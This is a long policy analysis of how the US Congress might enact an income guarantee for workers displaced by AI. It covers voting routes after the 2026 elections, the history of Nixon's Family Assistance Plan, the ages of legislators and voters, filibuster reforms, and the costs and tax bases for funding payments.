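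The ban on long-term deficits is the biggest obstacle to a permanent guarantee, because Congress would have to fund it permanently or give it an end date. In 2021 Democrats chose an end date for their larger child benefit, which families received monthly from July to December. Senate Democrats then could not agree on an extension, and the payments stopped.

### The votes from January 2027

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and Republicans at least 173, with three races undecided in late November, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The Democratic caucus will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The table uses the 259 House seats already certain for Democrats and assumes that every member votes.

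| Route | House votes needed | Senate votes needed | Democratic position | Trump's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 218 | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 4 senators short | Signature or inaction |
| Reconciliation | 218 | 51 | 41 representatives and 5 senators to spare | Signature or inaction |
| Ordinary bill with no filibuster | 218 | 51 | The same, if 51 senators first agree to end the filibuster | Signature or inaction |
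| Override of a veto | 290 | 67 | 31 representatives and 11 senators short | None |

Democrats need 51 senators rather than 50 because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans, as Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out.

Reconciliation looks like the easiest route, but six Democratic senators could block it, and several new ones, including James Talarico of Texas and Adam Hamilton of Kansas, represent Republican-leaning states. Gregory Wawro, a political scientist interviewed in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026), warns against expecting all 56 Democrats to vote together. Democrats also plan to spend their first 100 days reversing Medicaid cuts and restoring health insurance tax credits, and those two measures could easily fill the year's reconciliation bill, leaving no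 room for an income guarantee.

Before January 2029, every route except an override requires Trump to sign a bill or let it become law without his signature. Cross-party bills can still move quickly. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed its version of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up construction permits. The House agreed by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December and Trump signed it two days later, according to Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026). The White House promoted it as a way to lower costs and create jobs in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). But faster permits are much easier for Republicans to support than payments to people without work.

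The most plausible bill for cash payments before 2029 is one that Trump would want credit for. The Treasury printed his name on relief cheques in 2020. That December, Congress attached a second round of cheques, for $600 each, to the annual spending bills, and Trump held out for $2,000 for several days before signing. Democrats could likewise attach a small AI dividend to a spending bill that Congress has to pass. They would have to accept a smaller payment than most of them want and let Trump put his name on it.

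An override is much less likely. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defence bill. If unemployment rose as steeply as in 2020, enough Republicans might join the Democrats to override a veto, but Trump would probably sign the bill in those conditions, as he signed relief bills in March 2020.

### How much Congress enacts, and how fast

Congress passes fewer laws than it used to. It has averaged 455 per two-year term since 1981, according to USAFacts. The totals below for 2003 to 2018 and for 2023–24 come from the news site Legis1, and the total for 2019–20 comes from the Pew Research Center.

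| Congress | Years | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 108th | 2003–04 | 504 |
| 109th | 2005–06 | 483 |
| 110th | 2007–08 | 460 |
| 115th | 2017–18 | 443 |
| 116th | 2019–20 | 344 |
| 118th | 2023–24 | 274 |
| 119th | 2025–26 | 149 by 2 December 2026 |

The 119th Congress had enacted 121 laws by mid-October 2026, the second-lowest number at that point in four decades (DeSilver, 2026, *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*). The lowest was 106, in the 118th. Neither figure is a good guide to the final total, because legislators pass so many laws at the end of a Congress. The 118th had passed 137 laws by early December of its second year and doubled that in the remaining month or so.

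A count of laws also gives the renaming of a post office the same weight as the American Rescue Plan, so the decline doesn't prove that Congress has become less able to pass major legislation. The rush at the end of each term is better evidence of delay, since legislators needed a deadline even in a pandemic. The 116th Congress passed 44% of its laws in its last two months, including a $900 billion relief package that the parties had argued over since before the 2020 election. A $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits had run out at the end of July, and Congress did not replace it until late December, at half the amount.

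The typical time from introduction to law is harder to give because the official dates can be badly misleading. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, officially took 14 months because senators put its text into a bill on health insurance taxes introduced in the House in January 2019. Republicans had published their first draft of the relief law only eight days before Trump signed it.

Outside an emergency, the large laws with meaningful dates took roughly six weeks (the 2025 tax and spending law) to nearly eleven months (the Inflation Reduction Act) to pass. The Social Security Act took seven months. At the pace of job loss in Anthropic's extreme scenario, about 400,000 more Americans would be out of work after six weeks and 3 million after eleven months. This range includes only bills that passed, and the closest American precedent for an income guarantee spent three years in Congress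 without becoming law.

### From the automation scare to the Family Assistance Plan

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that automation would cause permanent unemployment, and in August 1964 Congress created a national commission to study the question. The New York Review of Books described the commission's purpose as exorcising "the specter of technological unemployment". Only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists, one of them Robert Solow of MIT.

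The alarm was already fading when President Johnson signed the commission into law on 19 August. He said that unemployment had dropped below 5% and was still falling (quoted in Mitchell 2024). The rate was under 4% by the time the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). The commission blamed weak demand for most unemployment, but it still proposed a floor under family incomes and suggested that Congress study a negative income tax. Congress did not act on the idea. In November 1969, another commission, which Johnson had appointed in 1968, recommended a negative income tax for all poor Americans.

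By then President Nixon had announced a plan of his own, for reasons that had little to do with automation. Michelmore's *“The New American Majority” and the Changing Politics of Welfare* traces the plan to his anger at a newspaper report in January 1969 about welfare fraud in New York. His adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan persuaded him that a bold reform could win over white workers in the North and voters in the South, and take the issue of poverty away from the Democrats. Another adviser, Arthur Burns, proposed a narrower reform that would cost about $1 billion in its first year, while the plan Nixon preferred would cost around $4 billion. Vice President Spiro Agnew warned that a national guarantee would start a bidding war in Congress.

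Nixon presented the Family Assistance Plan on television in August 1969. It covered only families with children, and able-bodied adults had to accept suitable work or training. A family of four with no other income would receive $1,600 a year, well under half of the official poverty line. The family could earn $720 without losing anything, and after that each extra dollar reduced the payment by 50 cents. For annual earnings E of at least $720, the payment was

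1,600 − 0.5 × (E − 720)

and it reached zero at $3,920. The plan would have covered 13 million more people than existing welfare, mostly in families where someone worked.

The House moved reasonably fast. The Ways and Means Committee approved the bill on 5 March 1970, five months after its introduction. Nixon (1970) called the committee's action "prompt and favorable" in *Statement About Approval of the Family Assistance Act of 1970*. The House passed the bill by 243 votes to 155 on 16 April, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 222*.

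The Senate Finance Committee then postponed its hearings and sent the plan back for changes. Members had complained that some working families would end up with less than families on welfare, and that people who earned more could lose housing, food and medical benefits at the same time. The administration's June revision, in the committee's *H.R. 16311, the Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970), tried to withdraw those benefits more gradually, which meant recipients would keep even less of each extra dollar they earned. The committee rejected the plan late that year and proposed a few local trials instead, but the full Senate ran out of time to settle even those.

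Nixon tried again in 1971, when the plan was part of the first bill of the new Congress. TIME's *The Nixon and Mills Bill* puts the new guarantee at $2,400 for a family of four. Wilbur Mills, the Democratic chairman of Ways and Means, was the bill's main defender in the House. He thought blocking the plan would hurt his party in elections. According to Voteview, the House voted 234 to 187 on 22 June against removing the plan from the bill. It then passed the bill.

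The higher payment was less generous than it looked, because it replaced food stamps. On the administration's original figures, a family with no earnings would have received $2,460 a year in cash and food stamps, so the higher payment would have left the poorest families $60 worse off. Working families would also have lost 67 cents of each extra dollar they earned, instead of 50.

By the end of 1971 the bill was in "legislative limbo", as TIME put it, while the administration concentrated on its new economic policies. The Finance Committee rejected the plan again in 1972. Senator Abraham Ribicoff offered a more generous guarantee on the Senate floor, but the Senate set it aside on 3 October by 52 votes to 24. Two days later the Senate passed the wider bill with money for trials instead of a guarantee, and House and Senate negotiators then removed the trials too. The law Nixon signed on 30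 October contained no part of the Family Assistance Plan.

Opponents on the right and left had defeated Nixon's plan for opposite reasons. Conservatives thought it would discourage work and add millions of people to the welfare rolls. Southern families, many of them Black, would have gained the most, and the conservative Southern Democrats who dominated the committee feared that this would weaken white control of the region's politics. On the left, the National Welfare Rights Organization demanded $5,500 a year with no work requirement, more than three times Nixon's original offer, and liberal senators introduced larger plans that had no chance of passing, in the bidding war that Agnew had predicted.

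The plan failed even though support had reached 65% in a Gallup poll that emphasised its work incentives. Few voters were demanding it, and Michelmore shows that within about two years Nixon himself saw it as a political loser. He thought that even people who stood to gain would respond more strongly as taxpayers than as possible recipients.

Congress was willing to guarantee incomes for people who weren't expected to work. In the summer of 1972 it made Social Security benefits rise automatically with the cost of living, as the Social Security Administration's *Legislative History* describes. The October law that left out Nixon's plan created Supplemental Security Income, a federal minimum income for poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled. The program began paying benefits in January 1974 and still does.

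A committee stopped the plan twice, and Ribicoff's version could not win even a simple majority, so the filibuster played almost no part in the plan's failure. A Democratic Senate in 2027 could defeat a cash payment in the same way if supporters of guaranteed jobs oppose it as a poor substitute for work and supporters of a full UBI oppose it as too small.

### Whether fewer veto points help

Britain has far fewer places where a bill can fail. A government with a majority in the House of Commons controls the timetable, the House of Lords can delay a bill by no more than a month if it deals only with taxes or spending, and no court can strike down an act of Parliament.

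Research suggests that such differences affect how generous welfare states are. A 1993 study by Evelyne Huber, Charles Ragin and John Stephens compared rich democracies from the 1950s to the 1980s. It found that countries whose constitutions spread power among presidents, second chambers, regions or referendums spent less on welfare, even after accounting for which parties had governed. Ellen Immergut's *Health Politics* (1992) explains how this worked for health insurance. Swedish governments could use their parliamentary majority to overrule doctors' objections, whereas Swiss opponents could threaten a referendum, and national insurance plans there repeatedly failed or shrank. The evidence comes from a small number of countries that differ in many other ways. The United States, for example, also has weak unions and has never had a large labour party, so its constitution can't fully explain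 how generous its welfare state is.

Having few veto points shortens only part of the delay in enacting a program. Britain's Parliament acted on the furlough scheme within days, but under the same constitution, Churchill's coalition put off the Beveridge reforms.

A law that is easy to pass should also be easy to repeal. Italy, for example, introduced a citizens' income in 2019. Giorgia Meloni's coalition won the September 2022 election, voted that December to phase it out, and had ended it by January 2024.

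The American filibuster protects benefits less than its supporters often suggest, because a party can also cut them through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Affordable Care Act survived a repeal attempt in July 2017 because three Republican senators voted against it. The 2025 reconciliation law reduced Medicaid and food aid with 51 votes. A president who supports a programme can veto cuts, but only until leaving office. If a programme has an end date, veto points help its opponents, who can end it by blocking renewal.

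Fear of being blamed by voters may protect benefits more than legislative procedure does. Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) compares cuts under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. Thatcher had far more control over her legislature, yet most of the British welfare state survived her government, partly because voters would have known whom to blame. This suggests that American supporters of an income guarantee would gain more than they lose by removing veto points, since the present rules make it hard to create a programme and relatively easy to shrink one.

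### Changing the rules

Ending the filibuster is the most ambitious reform under discussion. A simple majority of the Senate can do it by setting a new precedent, known as the nuclear option, which both parties have used for nominations. Supporters argue that voters who elect a majority should get the laws they voted for. Opponents reply that the 60-vote rule encourages debate and gives the minority some influence. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, calls changing the rule a "double-edged sword" because Republicans would have the same power when they next win. Trump spent much of 2026 pressing Republican senators to abolish the rule for the elections bill, but their leader said there weren't enough votes.

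The Democrats may not have the votes either. At least four members of their caucus (John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King) publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster, and two more would be enough to prevent it. Chuck Schumer, who kept his post as Democratic leader on 1 December against a challenger who wanted to end the filibuster, has not committed himself. Tomasky (2026), in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, thinks that a Democratic Senate under a Republican president should act now. One clear advantage is that neither party could immediately use the change to impose its whole programme. But ending the filibuster would do little for an income guarantee before 2029, because Democrats can already pass a cash payment through reconciliation and send it to Trump to sign or veto.

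Narrower changes to the filibuster have more support. One would require senators to keep speaking on the floor for as long as they want to block a bill. Schumer forced a vote on applying this rule to voting rights legislation in January 2022, but two Democrats joined the Republicans and defeated it. A talking filibuster would make obstruction harder, but a senator could still threaten to delay a bill near a deadline, as Huey Long showed in 1935 when he held up the money for old-age assistance. The Senate could instead exempt one category of bill, such as emergency income support. That category would be hard to define, since a majority could call almost any benefit an emergency measure to avoid the filibuster.

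Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed a package that would generally keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. It would also cut the floor time after a successful vote to end debate from 30 hours to 12. Mesa reports that the plan needs 67 votes and that its sponsors want a decision before Daines retires in January. The plan would be more useful for passing a modest deal on training or unemployment insurance than for passing a dividend that Republicans oppose.

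Widening reconciliation would help more with the design of an income guarantee. Congress could allow more reconciliation bills each year, or let income support continue past the budget period without matching revenue. The second change would mean supporters no longer had to choose an end date just to satisfy the Byrd rule. In 2025 Republicans got around part of that rule by counting the extension of expiring tax cuts as if it cost nothing. But the rule exists to stop a narrow majority from adding to deficits indefinitely. An unfunded guarantee would also be an obvious target for the next majority, which could use the same wider procedure to repeal it.

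A fast-track vote would address the problem that defeated Nixon's plan. Congress has sometimes promised to vote on trade agreements by a fixed date, with limited debate and no amendments. It could make a similar promise for income support, so that a plan from a commission or the Treasury would get a vote in both chambers within, say, 60 days of a formal finding of severe job loss. No committee could block the plan, and the ban on amendments would make it harder for legislators to bid up the payments. Unlike a law that starts payments automatically, a fast-track procedure would leave the final decision to the legislators in office at the time.

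Congress could still reject the plan in that final vote, and a ban on amendments gives great power to whoever writes the plan. Fast-track procedures are also easy to abandon. The 2010 health law created a board whose proposals for Medicare savings would have received quick votes, but the board never had any members and Congress abolished it in 2018. A fast-track law would need 60 Senate votes and Trump's acceptance, although each chamber can change its own rules without him. The House could adopt its part of the procedure by simple majority when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. In the Senate, 51 Democrats would have to agree to set a precedent, and some who oppose abolishing the filibuster might accept a guaranteed vote on one kind of bill.

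## Whether older legislators slow the response

The members of Congress who would vote on an income guarantee are, on average, more than thirty years older than the graduates firms have stopped hiring. Moyn (2026) argues in *Why we need to break the grip of 'oldigarchy'* that older Americans control power and wealth and lack urgency about the country's most pressing problems. If that is true of AI, Congress will act late because its members are too old to understand the threat to jobs or to prioritize the young people it affects.

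The ages of members of Congress are easy to establish. There is some evidence that age affects which issues politicians work on, but very little that it affects how fast they work.

### How old Congress is

The ages below come from Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* and USAFacts' *Is Congress representative of the American people?* Donors' ages come from Bonica and Grumbach's *Old money* (2025).

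| Group | Age |
|---|---|
| Average American, 2025 | 39.4 |
| Average American of voting age | 48.5 |
| Median House member, January 2025 | 57.5 |
| Median senator, January 2025 | 64.7 |
| Donor of the median campaign dollar | 66 |

Some of the age gap is unavoidable, because House members must be at least 25 and senators at least 30. Average ages in both chambers peaked around 2021, according to USAFacts.

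The 2026 elections will lower the average age of Congress only slightly. At least 109 House members, a quarter of the chamber, will be newcomers in January, more than after any election since at least 1998 (Radcliffe and Marriner, *How "wave babies" took over Congress*, 2026). But the members who stay will be two years older than when this Congress began, and the median first-term House member is about 50 (Drutman, *Why America Has the World's Oldest Politicians*). If departing members are of average age, the new House will average about 57.5, down from 57.9 in January 2025. The Senate's average will fall by less than a year, even with the arrival of James Talarico, who is 37, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate's Average Age Barely Budges* (2026).

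About 40% of US representatives are over 60, which Drutman says is almost twice the share in the next-oldest OECD country. The IPU's *Youth representation in parliament flatlines for first time in 12 years* (2026) reports that only 2.8% of members of national parliaments worldwide are 30 or under, unchanged since 2023.

Politicians in parliaments with younger members are not well ahead of Congress on income support, which suggests that old legislators are not the main cause of delay. Chueri and Törnberg found that national legislators rarely propose compensation for workers who lose out to AI.

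### What age changes

The main American evidence comes from Curry and Haydon's *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Senior Representation in Congress* (2018). They examined more than 13,000 bills that House members introduced between 2005 and 2008 and identified 463 that mainly concerned older people. They then separated subjects the New York Times covered heavily from those it covered less, and compared the effect of a member's own age with that of the older population in the member's district.

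A 2015 version of the paper *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Descriptive Representation in Congress* found that a 62-year-old member was 67% more likely than a 48-year-old to introduce a bill on less-covered subjects, such as elder abuse and nursing homes, regardless of how many older people lived in the district. On prominent subjects such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, the member's age made no significant difference. Members from districts where about 21% of residents were over 65 were almost twice as likely to introduce a bill as those from districts where about 11% were.

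The 67% difference amounts to a small number of extra bills, because only about 3% of all the bills concerned older people. Most bills also never become law. Newspaper coverage is a rough guide to importance, since by this measure Social Security counted as a less prominent subject.

If AI follows the same pattern, members' ages should matter most now, while few voters rank AI among their main concerns and members must decide for themselves whether to take it up. Voters' ages should matter more once layoffs dominate the news.

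Researchers in other countries have used close elections to separate the effect of a politician's age from the effect of the electorate. *Young versus Old Politicians in Local Politics* (Baskaran, Hessami and Schirner, 2024) studies councils in Bavaria, where voters choose between candidates on the same party's list. A handful of votes often decides which candidate gets a party's last seat. When a young candidate narrowly beats an older one, the council becomes younger largely by chance, while the electorate stays the same.

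Baskaran and colleagues found that a 10-point rise in the share of councillors aged 40 or under raised social spending's share of the budget by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 8.5%. Most of the extra money went to child care. The effect is fairly large, since ten points is between one and two seats on a typical 16-seat council. An extra young councillor had no more effect on councils that already had many, which suggests that young councillors persuaded their colleagues rather than outvoting them.

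*Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter* (McClean, 2023) compared Japanese towns where a younger candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where an older one did, drawing on 6,371 elections and interviews with 15 mayors. The younger mayors spent more on child welfare, especially on lasting investments such as daycare centres, and did not cut spending on the elderly. McClean attributes this to their stage of life and longer time horizons, not to a wish to win young voters. However, a master's thesis by Benitez Alahija, which also relied on close elections, found no evidence that younger mayors had stronger preferences for spending on preschools or long-term care.

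Many politicians under 40 deal with child care in their own families. Unemployment among new graduates, however, is more likely to affect the children of a 58-year-old legislator than those of a 38-year-old. The effect found in Bavaria and Japan could therefore be weaker for job loss from AI, or even reversed.

The closest evidence on speed comes from Italy, where *Old and Young Politicians*, by Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano, used records of about 23,000 mayoral terms to study what changed when a younger or older mayor took office. Younger mayors spent about as much as older ones and were no faster at providing the public goods they had budgeted for. They were more likely to increase investment just before an election. The study concerns the delivery lag more than the enactment lag, and a mayor has far more control over a town than a senator has over Congress, but it does not support the idea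 that young politicians get things done sooner.

The evidence on whether older legislators understand technology less well is mostly anecdotal. In April 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could sustain a business if users didn't pay. But Representative Don Beyer of Virginia began studying machine learning at university in his seventies.

### Older voters and donors

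Congress may be slow to help young workers, whatever the age of its members, because older Americans are the most likely to vote and already have something close to an income guarantee. They receive Social Security pensions, and the poorest can get Supplemental Security Income. Drutman reports that turnout is roughly 40 points higher among Americans over 65 than among those under 30, the widest gap in the OECD, although the surveys date from the 2010s. More than 90% of House districts are safe for one party, so the primary usually decides who wins, and primary voters are even older than those in general elections.

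Donors are older than voters. Bonica and Grumbach linked data on the ages of voters, donors and candidates. Comparing donations within the same district and by the same donor, they found that people were more likely to give to candidates close to their own age, and gave them more. *Old, Wealthy Democrats Are Sabotaging Their Own Party* (Heer, 2025) quotes their finding that only 9% of donated money came from donors aged 40 or younger. *Money Doesn't Buy Elections. It Does Something Worse* (Bonica) reports that a 65-year-old challenger raises $207 more per early donor than a 35-year-old in the same district. A young candidate who wants to campaign for unemployed graduates must therefore raise money mainly from people near retirement.

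These donors are rich as well as old, and it is hard to tell which matters more. Current Affairs' *Old People Aren't The Problem*, a reply to Moyn's book, blames wealth. A rich 35-year-old donor might be as unenthusiastic about a tax on AI companies as a rich 70-year-old.

Curry and Haydon's results for prominent subjects support the view that voters' ages matter more than legislators' ages. So does a 2022 version of the Bavarian study, in which Baskaran and colleagues found that the effect of young councillors depended on the age of the local population. But voters can't be the whole explanation, because in Bavaria and Japan younger politicians spent differently even when chance had put them in office.

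Older voters also do not necessarily oppose paying people who are out of work. In Just Capital's poll, every age group except the youngest adults ranked a direct payment first. Older voters may feel less urgency than people who have rent due.

### Old legislators who acted quickly

The Congress that approved direct payments within days in March 2020 was about as old as the present one. The median age in its House was 58.0 at the start of the term. The next House, with a median age of 58.9, passed the American Rescue Plan. In Roll Call's *Congress' wide age gap comes into focus* (2026), Curry points out that some of the most productive recent Congresses have been among the oldest.

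Younger legislators have also blocked income guarantees. Russell Long, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee when it stopped Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, was in his early fifties. Wilbur Mills, the plan's main defender in the House, was nine years older.

Two of the most ambitious proposals of 2026 came from older senators. Bernie Sanders, who proposed the public fund of AI stock, is 85, and Ron Wyden, who wrote the bill on automatic payments, is 77. Wyden is also the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which puts him in line to chair it. The seniority system usually makes younger members wait for such posts, but in this case it may put an advocate of income support in charge of the committee that blocked Nixon's plan.

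The pandemic is an imperfect comparison for a crisis that mainly affects the young, because the virus was most dangerous to older people and the cheques went to pensioners as well as workers. A UBI or an AI dividend would also pay pensioners, which would give older voters and legislators a direct interest in passing it. They would have much less interest in wider unemployment insurance. But a universal payment would also go to about 60 million people over 65, most of whom don't depend on a wage.

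### Age limits and term limits

In a July 2026 CNN poll reported by Roll Call, nearly six in ten Americans called it a major problem that a quarter of Congress was over 70. North Dakota voters have approved a ban on serving in Congress for anyone who would turn 81 during their term, according to Reason's *Can America Get Out of the Gerontocracy Trap?*. A court would probably strike down the ban if a candidate challenged it, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that states can't add to the Constitution's requirements for members of Congress. The Court also ruled in 1969 that the House can't exclude an elected member who meets those requirements.

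A national age or term limit would therefore need a constitutional amendment, which requires approval by two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and by 38 states. The states can act quickly when they agree, as in 1971, when they took 100 days to lower the voting age to 18. But an age limit would first need the votes of many of the members it would force out. Exempting everyone already in office could win them over, but it would delay most of the effect by a decade or more.

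The best argument for an age limit is the risk that older legislators will become ill or die in office. The Brennan Center cites studies in which about half of people over 80 had dementia or another cognitive impairment. Five House members have died during the current Congress, four of them aged 70 or older. In May 2025 the House passed its first version of the cuts to Medicaid and food aid by 215 votes to 214, with three Democratic seats empty because their holders had died that year. With margins this narrow, a few vacancies can decide whether a benefit survives, although Republican leaders might have found more votes if they had needed them.

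An age limit would also remove supporters of an income guarantee. Parliamentum's *Gerontocracy in the United States vs the Rise of Generation X in Canada* (2021) notes that Canada's appointed senators must retire at 75. The same rule in the United States would require Sanders and Wyden to retire.

Countries with term limits have significantly more young members of parliament than the global average, according to BGIPU, the British group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, though these countries also differ from others in many other ways. But when John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 American states in 2002, they found that term limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won office. The limits did shift power from legislatures to governors. In Congress, the average House member already serves only about eight years. Drutman gives the median age of first-term senators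 as 55, and replacing members more often would not make Congress young if the new members are middle-aged.

Drutman would instead elect the House by proportional representation, so that parties could list young candidates alongside experienced ones. He co-founded a group that campaigns for this, but other research also finds more young legislators under proportional systems. Congress could make the change by ordinary law, because only a 1967 statute requires single-member districts. The bill would still need 60 Senate votes and Trump's acceptance, and it could not change the House's membership before January 2029.

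Voters can replace older members sooner than any of these reforms would. In 2026 primary challengers defeated several Democratic incumbents in their late sixties and seventies, and nearly two dozen members aged 70 or over chose to retire.

### Technical advice for Congress

Legislators of any age could get better advice. From the 1970s until 1995, Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which explained new technologies and set out policy options without recommending one. In February 1986, the office published a report on workers displaced by technology and trade. In August 1988, Congress passed laws on notice of mass layoffs and on retraining, although it is hard to know how much the report contributed.

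In 1995, a new Republican majority cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment and reduced House committee staff by a third. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so an annual spending bill could revive it. The House tried to revive it in 2019 with $6 million, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some of the same work.

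The old office often took 18 months or more to complete a major report, and hiring staff would add to that time. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, millions more Americans would be out of work after 18 months. A study can also give legislators a reason to wait, and it would not end the disagreement over AI's effect on jobs, because experts disagree too.

Adding economists and legal drafters to the tax committees would probably save more time. These staff could work out in advance how to define an AI company, value its shares and write the rules for a dividend, so a bill would be ready when members wanted one. The House sets its committees' budgets by resolution early in each new Congress, without needing approval from the Senate or the president, so it could start hiring in the first months of 2027.

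## Raising the money

Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, roughly half of what the federal government expects to collect in taxes in 2030. Much of that money would go back to the people who paid it in taxes, so the net transfer between Americans would be far smaller. Congress would still have to vote for taxes that raise the full sum.

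### Gross and net cost

Suppose a new flat tax of 20% on all income, on top of existing taxes, funds the payment. A person with an income of Y gains or loses

12,000 − 0.2 × Y

a year, which comes to zero at $60,000. The table applies this to five adults whose incomes average $60,000.

| Income | Payment | New tax | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
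| $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 | −$4,000 |
| $160,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 | −$20,000 |

The government pays out $60,000 and collects $60,000, but only $24,000 moves from the two best-paid people to the other three. If incomes across the country followed the same pattern, the net transfer would be 40% of the gross cost, or about $1.3 trillion. The tax would cover the gross cost only if Americans had $16.2 trillion of taxable income, roughly what they now report on their tax returns.

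A negative income tax could leave all five people with the same money as the UBI. The government would pay each person $12,000, minus 20 cents for each dollar they earned up to $60,000, and tax anything above that at 20%. Public spending would then appear to be $24,000 instead of $60,000.

The gross figure tends to dominate political debate because official budget estimates list the payments as spending and the tax as revenue, and opponents can quote either. Workers would also see the tax on every payslip. Someone earning $60,000 would receive $1,000 a month, pay $1,000 a month more in tax, and have to trust that the payment would last as long as the tax. They would also lose some real income whenever they earned more, because they would keep 20 cents less of every extra dollar. The net figure is a better measure of redistribution, but estimating how far tax rates have to rise requires the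 gross figure.

Paying only people without work would be far cheaper. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, $12,000 a year for each of the 14 million additional people out of work would cost $168 billion, about a twentieth of the UBI.

### What the AI companies could pay

Many voters like an income guarantee better if AI companies pay for it. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had taken in $17 billion that quarter, and The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion. At that rate, the two companies would take in $108 billion a year. Dividing all of it among 270 million adults would give each person $400 a year, or $33 a month, and leave the companies nothing for computers or staff. Both had operating losses that quarter, so a tax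 on their profits would probably have raised nothing.

Their revenue is growing fast, though. Anthropic's was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. A dividend of $100 a month for every adult would cost $324 billion a year. A 20% tax on the two companies' revenue could cover that if the revenue grew fifteenfold, to $1.6 trillion. This would take less than two years at Anthropic's latest growth rate of 47% a quarter, but that rate was down from about 144% the quarter before. To fund the $12,000 UBI, the same tax would need revenue of $16 trillion, about half the size of the US economy.

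AI developers are also only some of the winners. Goldman Sachs expects a few large cloud companies to spend $581 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes. That is more than five times the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of the spending goes to chipmakers, builders and power companies. A firm that replaces a $4,000-a-month employee with $1,200 of AI keeps the other $2,800, unless competition forces it to cut prices. Most of the gain could therefore go to ordinary employers, their shareholders and their customers.

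Writers on both sides of the debate over taxing capital think AI alone is a poor tax base. In the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon argue that an AI tax would do much less than its supporters hope, and that Congress should tax capital income more effectively in general. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel argues that the AI tax base is too small and would shrink too quickly if taxed, but he also thinks broader capital taxes would reduce investment and eventually wages.

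### The shrinking tax base

Replacing workers with machines reduces tax revenue just as more people need support. The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 and only $404 billion in corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. The top federal rate on wages is 37%, compared with 21% on company profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which hold much of the country's capital, also get tax advantages, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

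An unmarried worker earning $48,000 a year generates about $7,300 in payroll taxes, including the employer's share, and about $3,600 in federal income tax. If software replaces the worker at no cost, the employer's profit rises by about $51,700. At an effective tax rate of 15%, the government collects about $7,800 on that profit instead of the $10,900 in taxes on the worker's wages, and the worker may claim $12,000 in unemployment benefits over six months. Revenue falls further if the employer pays part of the saving to an AI company that makes no profit.

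Faster growth would raise some of the money, but not enough. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion, or $800 per adult (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their present share of national income. Even this larger gain would cover only a fifth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office forecasts for that year.

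Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, look thirty years ahead. In their most severe scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, labour force participation falls by 4, and wealthy owners of capital receive all the extra income. The economy ends up 35% larger than it would have been without this effect of AI. Federal debt, on course to rise from 101% of GDP to 175%, would instead reach 126%. The improvement is no bigger than in a scenario with half as much extra growth, because part of the gains in that scenario goes to well-paid workers, who pay more tax on them than owners of capital do. If workers in the top fifth shared in the gains of the severe scenario, debt would be lower by another 45% of GDP.

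Most of the improvement also depends on spending restraint. In the simplest scenario, where everyone's income grows at the same rate, debt falls by 39 percentage points relative to the forecast. Of these, 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. An income guarantee would use up some or all of the savings from slower spending growth.

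In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the main burden of taxation to move away from labour in the longer term. Their working paper, *Public finance in the age of AI*, divides this change into two stages. In the first, wages shrink but people still consume much of what the economy produces, so governments should rely more on taxing consumption. They should tax the AI services that people buy for themselves but not the AI that firms use as equipment, since a tax on equipment discourages investment. In the second, AI systems might use a large share of output to build more machines instead of supplying people, and governments might then have to tax that accumulation directly.

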